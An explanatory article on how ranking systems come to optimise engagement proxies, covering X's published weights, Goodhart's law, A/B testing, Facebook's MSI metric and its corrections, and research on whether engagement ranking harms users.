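# Correcting harmful metrics in deployed recommendation and ranking systems

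## How does a ranking system come to optimise a proxy for what people value?

A ranking system is software that puts items or people in order. Social networks use such systems to arrange the posts in a feed, video services use them to choose what plays next, and some hospitals and housing agencies use them to decide who gets help first. It is usually hard to measure the outcome that matters, such as whether an hour of videos was worth watching or how sick a patient is. Engineers therefore choose something they can count, called a proxy metric, and build the system around it. On a feed, the proxy is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. In a hospital programme, it may be the predicted cost of a patient's care.

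Almost every ranking relies on a proxy, and many proxies work well enough. The hard cases are those in which a proxy stays in use even after people have documented the harm it does. This happens partly because of how ranking systems work.

### One feed request

When someone opens Facebook, far more posts are available than that person will ever read. Meta, which owns Facebook, has published an account of how the system chooses and orders them. The system first gathers recent posts from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaving out those that break the site's rules. For each post it looks up thousands of signals, such as who posted it, how many comments it has and how long this user tends to spend on photos. More than 100 models use those signals to predict what the user will do, such as comment, share, keep watching or hide the post. The system combines the predictions into one relevance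 score per post and sorts by it, while avoiding long runs of posts from the same source. Finally, it adds advertisements and recommended posts from strangers.

The app then records what the user did. Each time it displays a post, it creates one training example, which pairs the signals with a label. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether the user commented. Engineers retrain the models on new examples, which slightly changes the forecasts for the next request.

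A ranking system comes to optimise a proxy through the labels used to train its models. The models learn to predict comments, for example, because a comment leaves a record, unlike a feeling of time well spent. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that this substitution favours fast, emotional reactions over considered judgments. These reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that engineers tune for predictive accuracy will mostly learn them. Meta acknowledges that "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value, and gives this as its reason for combining many predictions, including some from models trained on survey answers.

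Retraining also creates a feedback loop, because what the system shows determines what data it collects. A post that nobody saw leaves no evidence that anyone would have liked it. Lerman's example is the MusicLab experiment, which involved no personalisation. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists while a chart ranked the songs only by earlier downloads. A few songs received most of the downloads, but these were different songs in identical copies of the experiment. A song's quality, which the researchers measured among listeners who saw no ranking, was a poor predictor of its success.

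### The value model

The step that turns many forecasts into one score is the value model. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here i stands for each behaviour the system predicts, such as liking or commenting. pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will do behaviour i on seeing this post (for something like watch time, it is a predicted amount instead). The weight wᵢ is a number the company picks for how much that behaviour counts, and it can be negative for behaviours such as reporting a post. Σ means "add these up".

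Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. If a like counts for 1 and a comment for 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, so B ranks first. If the comment weight is cut to 2, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.10, so A ranks first. The two posts tie when a comment counts for 3.

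Only the weights changed between those two orderings; the user, the posts and the predictions stayed the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgment by the platform. Better data can correct a bad forecast, but it can't settle whether a comment is worth 2 likes or 15, because that depends on what the company thinks the feed is for. Facebook's 2018 decision to favour comments and shares was a judgment of this kind.

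### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, is the one large platform whose ranking formula outsiders can read in some detail. Twitter first released code in March 2023, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A new release in January 2026 disappointed the researchers Engadget interviewed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). On 13 August 2026, X added a file with its working weights, according to a Russian-language news story (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026).

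JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, traces a request through it. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, predicts about sixty behaviours for each, and computes the weighted sum. A series of rules then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. X may also raise one little-viewed post from a small account to around fifteenth place, which gives the system some data on posts it would otherwise never show. X keeps fifty posts, removes some through visibility checks, and shows 35.

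The weights have kept moving. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on each release, also written with AI help, gives the values for early December. Some of them stand beside the August values here:

| Predicted behaviour | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
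| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, and JOPR points out that X sets them partly to offset how rare an action is. If a viewer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts 0.00234 from the post's score. A 5% chance of a like adds 0.025, about ten times as much. In August people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

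Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would leave the feed unchanged. It is therefore hard to say whether X strengthened or weakened the "not interested" penalty over the autumn. The penalty grew from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight of a copied link, but shrank from about 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. A change in one weight is hard to interpret as a change of policy without checking the others.

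In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's public code backwards from the finished timeline and hit 13 dead ends, where running code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The later August release filled in some of what was missing, notably the weights, but it does not address their more general point that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code that runs.

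### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the general pattern in which a measure that tracks something well stops doing so when people select or optimise hard on the measure.

Imagine 1,000 candidate posts and give each a value to the reader from 0 to 10. There are 890 dull posts with value 2, and readers click on them 2% of the time. There are 100 good posts with value 8 and a click rate of 8%. The other 10 are bait, with a value of 0 and a click rate of 15%. Clicks are a respectable proxy here. Across the whole pool their correlation with value is about 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Now rank by click rate and show only the top of the list:

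| Posts shown | Average value |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2.6 |
| Top 110 | 7.3 |
| Top 35 | 5.7 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

Selecting gently for clicks nearly triples the average value of the posts shown. Selecting harder loses some of that gain, and the hardest selection fills the screen with clickbait. The proxy is the same throughout, but the posts with extreme click rates are disproportionately those that earn clicks for reasons other than being good. A feed that shows 35 posts out of several thousand always selects this hard, and an analyst who checked only the overall correlation would miss the problem.

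The example also assumes that the posts stay the same, which understates the problem, because writers learn what a ranking rewards and produce more of it. Giving weight to replies rewards posts written to attract them, and by November 2026 X had added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to Mick, X says predicted replies will no longer count towards the score of a post with the reply label, although the final switch that would put this into effect is not in the public code.

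### How companies judge a change

A company that suspects a weight is wrong runs an A/B test before changing it for everyone. A random sample of users gets the changed system, another random sample stays on the old one, and analysts compare the two. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain is an effect of the change.

The comparison needs a measure, and the most readily available one is again engagement. TikTok's launch of a new way of finding candidate videos is typical. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives gains of about 4.1% in engagement with the category of content the method was built for and 0.0111% in engagement overall. The overall gain is roughly one extra unit of engagement for every nine thousand, yet it was statistically significant. Tests on this scale can detect very small changes, but only in what the log records.

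Companies also track retention, which is whether users come back, usually measured as the number of daily or monthly active users. The business depends more directly on retention, but retention changes slowly, so a company may measure the effect with a holdout, a group of users who don't get the change until months after everyone else. Most tests also have guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. A team might be free to launch any change that raises watch time, as long as daily users fall by no more than 0.1% and reports of bullying do not rise.

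The proxy is therefore in both the value model and the test that decides whether a new value model may launch. In the example of posts A and B, a team might propose cutting the comment weight from 15 to 2 because too many of the comments are quarrels. In the test, post A rises, post B sinks and the number of comments drops. If comments are the measure of success, the change fails because it did what the team intended. A guardrail on total engagement can block it in the same way.

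### Documented harm and the depths of correction

A harm is documented when a company's own researchers measure it, an outside study finds it, or a court makes a finding about it. Company researchers have the logs and can run experiments, but their employer decides who reads the results. Outsiders mostly work from what the feed displays. Bekavac and Mayer note that such methods can show how a system behaves without showing why, and they cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one in which anyone had inspected source code. Courts can compel documents and testimony, but they decide legal questions, such as whether a company misled its users, and their rulings may reveal little about how much damage a particular metric did.

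The smallest correction to a ranking system is to change a weight, as X did when it cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. Engineers can do this by editing a configuration file. Changing a label is a larger correction because a model must learn to predict something new. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, but IBTimes UK cautioned in *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) that the effect on users' feeds was uncertain.

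A company can also add a constraint, a rule that applies however high a post's score is. Suppose post C has a 0.60 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. With weights of 1 for likes and 15 for comments, it scores 0.75 and beats post B's 0.49, because enough likes can always make up for missing comments in a weighted sum. Raising the comment weight would put B ahead only if the weight went above 28. A rule that halves the score of any post with less than a 0.02 chance of a comment would instead put C below B, at 0.375, without changing the weights.

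Li and Gao tested this idea in a simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, calibrated on posts from the 2024 US election. They wanted to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites. Changing the weights did little and sometimes increased the advantage. Holding back posts with few predicted replies and quotes reduced it considerably, with no loss of engagement. The result depends on their premise that replies are a sign of thought, which may be doubted because angry threads also attract replies. The data give the premise some support, since among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for low-credibility posts and 46% for high-credibility ones. However, this was a simulation, and real writers would adapt to the rule.

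A company can make a deeper change by replacing the objective, so that the system ranks by something other than engagement and tests judge changes by the new objective too. This is a much larger request than a new weight, because it means giving up the measure everyone has used to judge success. The last resort is to withdraw the system. A public agency can stop using a score, and a social network can show posts newest first, as Facebook does in a separate tab beside its ranked feed. Newest-first order is still a ranking, and it favours whoever posts most often.

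## Why did Facebook keep its 2018 ranking metric after its own researchers reported harm?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts in its News Feed by a new metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares. Before the end of the year, employees were reporting that MSI rewarded posts that made people angry. Facebook revised the metric several times but kept it, and in 2020 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held back a broader correction that his staff had proposed.

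Most of what outsiders know about this decision comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team, gave to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They suggest that Facebook judged corrections to its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric partly by whether they reduced MSI, so it made corrections that reduced it only slightly and was reluctant to make any that might reduce it more.

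### Falling engagement and the launch of MSI

Comments, likes and reshares (posts that pass on someone else's post) all fell during 2017, as did original posts, which had been declining for years. Hagey and Horwitz write in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, that employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

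Facebook's public reason for the change was users' well-being. *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, by Warzel, describes a review of research that Facebook published in December 2017. According to the review, people who spend a lot of time reading without interacting tend to feel worse afterwards. The review also cited a study by Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, in which people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression, especially when they talked with close friends. Zuckerberg presented the new ranking as a sacrifice and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

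The well-being argument was more than a cover for the business one. An employee in an internal training video gave both, saying that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The weakness was that MSI went beyond the research. Kraut's study supported talking with close friends, but MSI also gave points for arguing with strangers.

### How Facebook set the points

The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version ready by the end of December. Metz's CNN report on the internal documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes a 21 December note whose writers asked how they could set the weights scientifically in little over a month.

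The team used two main kinds of evidence. First, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Second, the team analysed experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write.

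Those experiments measured what encourages people to post, not what other people benefit from reading. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done a "significant amount" of research and run three tests of the scale, at various strengths, on some users before launch.

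These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two reports agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points rather than 15 for a reply accepting an event invitation. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Interactions between members of the same group were multiplied by 0.5, and those between strangers by 0.3.

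A five-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes before any reduction for social distance. The formula did not distinguish an insult from a condolence. The closeness multipliers reflected people's survey answers, but the gap between 1 point and 30 was large enough to outweigh them.

Facebook used meaningful social interactions (MSI) both as part of the ranking formula and as the measure of the feed's success, so a post that provoked a long argument ranked higher and also counted as evidence that the feed was working.

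### Growth under the new metric

MSI worked by the company's business measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, it also increased revenue and time spent on the News Feed. But Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less on other parts of Facebook, such as videos.

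The metric also benefited users. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful.

Facebook quickly adjusted MSI where it reduced the number of users. In April 2018, three months after launch, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more recommended video. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits to the app.

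Facebook reduced its reliance on MSI within months, country by country, when it was losing users, so technical difficulty can't be the main reason it responded more slowly to evidence of other harms.

### What the metric rewarded

Some of the complaints came from people whose income depended on the feed. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Under the metric, 16,000 significant comments would have been worth 144,000 points even if every commenter had been replying to a stranger. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals did much worse, and Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

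Peretti had an obvious interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but an analysis inside Facebook that November supported his claim. Its author compared comments and clicks on links to BuzzFeed and found that links with more negative comments received more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. Neither necessarily caused the other, since a provocative article might attract both, but the correlation was enough to guide a publisher choosing what to write next. The author warned that some publishers would do what was profitable even if it harmed their readers.

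The evidence from politics was what parties told Facebook. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported complaints from several European parties, which said they now had to publish far more negative material because engagement with positive posts and policy posts had dropped. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

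Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, the 80% figure was one team's estimate, and the researchers had no comparison group of parties unaffected by MSI. Still, the parties were well placed to know how they had responded to an incentive, and their admission was unflattering. The reports are better evidence of what parties chose to post than of what voters came to believe.

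Facebook also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had decreased. Its data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices louder, and one called this an "increasing liability".

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that this was why Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. One of the team's tools was demotion, which lowers a post's score without removing the post. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation published on 26 October 2021, reports that Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, but that a few posts had scores as high as a billion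 and stayed at the top of the feed even after halving. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

### Downstream MSI

Integrity staff eventually focused on one part of the ranking formula, which the company called downstream MSI. Ordinary MSI predictions were about what the person viewing a post would do. Downstream MSI raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

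Suppose the feed can show a user either a friend's photo or a political rumour. The photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a significant comment, so its direct score is 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. The rumour has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a significant comment and a 2% chance of a reshare without text. Its direct score is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.45, so the photo ranks first.

Now suppose the system also predicts that, if this user reshares the rumour, people further along the chain will add interactions worth 40 points. A 2% chance of 40 points adds 0.80 and takes the rumour to 1.25. It overtakes the photo, which hardly anyone would reshare. (These numbers are invented, and Facebook's actual formula was more complicated.)

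The forecast in this example may be accurate. The rumour ranks first because it really would generate more comments and shares. If Facebook removed the downstream term, some of those interactions would not happen, and MSI would fall.

In April 2019 a data scientist made a related proposal to reduce the spread of "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. He argued that harmful posts can go viral before staff catch them. Teams later tested reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information. This helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

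The limit to two categories mattered because Facebook relied on classifiers, models that sort posts by subject, to recognise which posts belonged to them. The classifiers missed many. In October 2021 Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that 80 or 90% of even this sensitive content still went through the original ranking (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*). She did not explain where the figure came from, but Facebook staff working on countries at risk of violence made the same basic complaint. Their undated internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, gives the civic classifier's poor coverage in many of those countries as a reason to remove the downstream share prediction from all content.

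The staff planned a month-long test on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three groups of users would each get a different change, and a fourth would serve as a control. One change would slow posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares. Another would lower the ranking of posts at least two reshares from the original, and the third would remove the downstream prediction. None required a classifier to analyze a post's content, which made them useful in languages where Facebook had few moderation tools. The staff also thought the changes were easier to defend because they affected how posts spread regardless of what the posts said. The test would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and sessions.

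### Zuckerberg's decision in April 2020

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with several proposals, including one to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health content. In a memo about the meeting, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, she told colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

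Haugen gave the Senate a harsher account, saying that Zuckerberg had declined to remove downstream MSI, even only in countries at risk of violence, if doing so affected the overall metric at all. Stepanov's memo deserves more weight because she wrote it at the time, about her own briefing. The memo's word "material" left room for a small loss in the metric. Hagey and Horwitz also report that changes were already under way in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

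Even the milder version of the condition was very hard to meet, because Facebook was using MSI itself to decide whether a correction to MSI was acceptable. A condition on daily users or sessions would have protected the business more directly. Facebook's ranking team had concluded a year earlier that pursuing MSI no longer did much for sessions, so it isn't clear how much a drop in MSI would have reduced growth by then.

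Haugen's theory, which she had worked out with Horwitz, was that Facebook defended the metric because employees' bonuses depended on MSI. She added that "this is just our interpretation", but some coverage left that out. Ordonez (2021), in *Key takeaways from Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's Senate testimony*, reported only that Haugen claimed bonuses were tied to the system. Facebook (2021) had already told the Senate in writing that employee evaluation "does not turn on any single goal or metric", although the same answer lists engagement among the goals. Bonuses may well have made teams reluctant to propose a change that hurt MSI, but they explain less about Zuckerberg, who presumably was not motivated by a bonus.

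Others suspect political caution. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin argue in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that internal documents contradict Facebook's denial that it withheld feed changes because of their effect on one party. Public Policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes, according to an internal Facebook document on political influence. Politics therefore plausibly influenced ranking in general, but the reason Stepanov recorded in April 2020 was MSI.

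In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. His reasoning was close to what the integrity staff had been saying, but the announcement came nearly a year and a half after the meeting, and after user surveys and criticism over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

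### The angry reaction

Facebook fully corrected the weight it gave the angry emoji. In 2017 it had given each reaction emoji five times the weight of a like, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort and so signals a stronger feeling. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member who warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

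All the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points sometime in the next nine months, and in September 2020 it told employees that the weight would go to zero around 1 October.

| Period | Points per angry reaction | What 20 angry reactions were worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to at least December 2019 | 5 | 100 likes |
| By September 2020 | 1.5 | 30 likes |
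| From about 1 October 2020 | 0 | Nothing |

Leaving closeness aside, a post with 20 angry reactions and 50 likes would have earned 150 points under the original weights, beating a post with 100 likes and no reactions, which would have earned 100. The first post's score would have dropped to 80 when an angry reaction was worth 1.5 points, and to 50 when it was worth zero.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Nieman Lab, citing the Post's investigation, reports these findings but not the size of the reductions. The result suggests that making a ranking safer does not always reduce engagement.

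Removing the points for angry reactions also had fewer drawbacks than other corrections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticised the Post's coverage, notes that angry was the least used of the emojis and that people chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often. At equal weights, angry reactions would have supplied less than 4% of the combined points from the two. Cato is right that love had far more influence on the feed as a whole. However, angry reactions were concentrated on a minority of posts, which were more likely to be harmful, so they could still make a large difference to those posts. This concentration would also explain why removing the points did so much good with so few drawbacks, but it does not show that Facebook could have removed downstream MSI as easily.

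Facebook considered more than measurements when it chose a weight of zero. In a July 2020 document, employees wrote that they had asked the communications staff whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In the same round of changes, Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

Warzel argues that a network of Facebook's size will do harm whatever its engineers adjust, since the feed encouraged passive scrolling before 2018 and fights afterward. Changing the weight given to the angry reaction reduced several kinds of harm at once, which is a reason to doubt the strongest version of that view. It does not refute his broader claim that no adjustment would make Facebook good for people.

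### Facebook's reply and the leaked documents

*What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) gave Facebook's main answer to the Journal's reporting. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He wrote that some ideas for improvement have drawbacks worse than the problem, and that a company that declines one proposal may still be working on others. The angry reaction and the civic and health change both support his last point. He did not discuss the April 2020 meeting, or why a fall in MSI should count as a drawback worth avoiding.

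Facebook's other replies addressed broader claims than its researchers had made. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. In a memo to employees that Fortune (2021) quotes, Clegg denied that social media is "the primary cause of polarization". Both statements may be correct, but the researchers had written in their memos that MSI rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties had noticed.

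After the hearing, the company also attacked Haugen's standing, saying that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. This weakens her as a witness to Zuckerberg's motives but has little bearing on Stepanov's memo or the table of points.

The Facebook Papers contain more than 1,300 documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, explains how the news site Gizmodo began publishing them in 2022, after outside experts helped to review and redact them. The record has substantial gaps. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, calls it "unfiltered, if fragmented", and Gizmodo withheld two parts of an internal series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information.

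Haugen chose the documents because she believed that Facebook was doing harm. They are strong evidence for particular facts, such as the weight of an emoji on a given date or the warning that a data scientist sent. But a reader cannot use them to work out proportions, such as how many proposed fixes Facebook accepted for each one it refused, or how often its researchers looked for harm and found none.

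The leaked documents also include arguments among colleagues, which are easy to mistake for company findings. Employees wrote freely on internal message boards, and in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker warned that this "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread. A May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" argued that ranked feeds had made friendship on Facebook less meaningful, and other employees disagreed in the comments.

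### The feed ranking Facebook describes now

Facebook has kept moving away from some of what MSI once promoted. Its algorithm changes made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). As of March 2026, Meta's public account of feed ranking listed a predicted angry reaction, which once raised a post's score five times as much as a predicted like, among the signals that lower a post's ranking.

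Meta still uses much of the older design. It sorts its predictions into groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable, and says it tends to use the first group most. That group includes the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post through some combination of commenting, reacting, sharing and viewing. It also includes the number of further comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, which is very close to the idea behind downstream MSI. The second group includes a prediction, trained on survey answers, of whether the user will find the post worth their time. Meta does not publish the weights.

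## How strong is the evidence that ranking by engagement causes harm?

Facebook's researchers learned a lot about which posts MSI promoted but much less about how those posts affected readers. Outside research has a similar gap. Someone who calls engagement ranking harmful may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that it shows people things they would not choose on reflection, that it amplifies hostile or distressing posts, or that it changes people's attitudes or damages their health.

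Different claims of harm need different evidence. Researchers can find out whether a feed matches people's considered wishes by asking them about particular posts. To measure amplification, they must compare the ranked feed with another ordering of posts for the same person. To show an effect on attitudes or health, they must randomly assign people to different feeds and wait. The evidence for amplification is fairly strong, at least for political posts on Twitter (now X). Effects on attitudes are small and appear in only some experiments. The evidence about teenagers' health is the hardest to connect to ranking, because the main experiments on ranking enrolled only adults.

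### Why longer visits can leave people worse off

Companies usually infer what people want from their behavior, so they take a longer visit as a sign of a happier user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this inference can fail even at a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills the potato chip bowl after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

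The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. The time each item takes would have been worth W elsewhere.

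A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the reflective self gains v − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps scrolling for as long as the items appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

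A higher p makes visits longer and users worse off. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reflective self foresees that a visit would leave the user worse off, so the user quits. Up to that point, a company raising p would see only growth. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only p changes, the value of p that makes visits longest leaves the user with no welfare.

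Now suppose the company leaves p at zero and finds content that holds people's interest longer, which raises q to 0.95. Visits again average 20 items, but welfare per visit is 20. An A/B test that records only visit length can't distinguish this improvement from the change that took welfare to zero.

In the model, compulsive content can raise welfare, because what hooks people may also be what they enjoy. If raising p from 0 to 1 also raised the average value of an item steadily from 2 to 2.4, welfare would rise from 10 to 11 by the time p reached 0.5, then fall to zero at a p of about 0.93. Engagement would be a good guide to welfare only until p reached 0.5.

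The model shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, which is reasonable for someone who regrets a lost evening but less obviously right for someone who feels guilty about harmless fun. Finally, it assumes that users can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile and stay away if it won't be, so their expected welfare never falls below zero. Real people who misjudge could be worse off for visiting and still keep coming back.

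### What users said about their own feeds

An audit of Twitter provides some of the best evidence from real feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 US users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension they installed collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

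The comparison with followed accounts matters because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Many earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement but did not check whether users had simply chosen to follow emotional accounts.

For each tweet, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Ranked tweets scored slightly higher than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), but ranked political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political tweets. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. So, at least for politics, the ranking that increased use chose tweets that people were less likely to say they wanted. Both differences are small, and the overall result favours the ranking,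 so the audit does not support the view that people would reject most of what engagement ranking shows them.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for a broader mismatch between users' values and those that X's ranking promotes. They recruited 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and asked about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted from among those accounts correlated slightly negatively with the users' own, averaging −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly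 positive.

The researchers suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that did not. In Twitter's 2023 code, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so a user who keeps arguing with a certain kind of post may be shown more of it. This explanation is plausible, but the personal engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence than asking users directly about a post, since someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime.

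### Anger and hostility in the ranked feed

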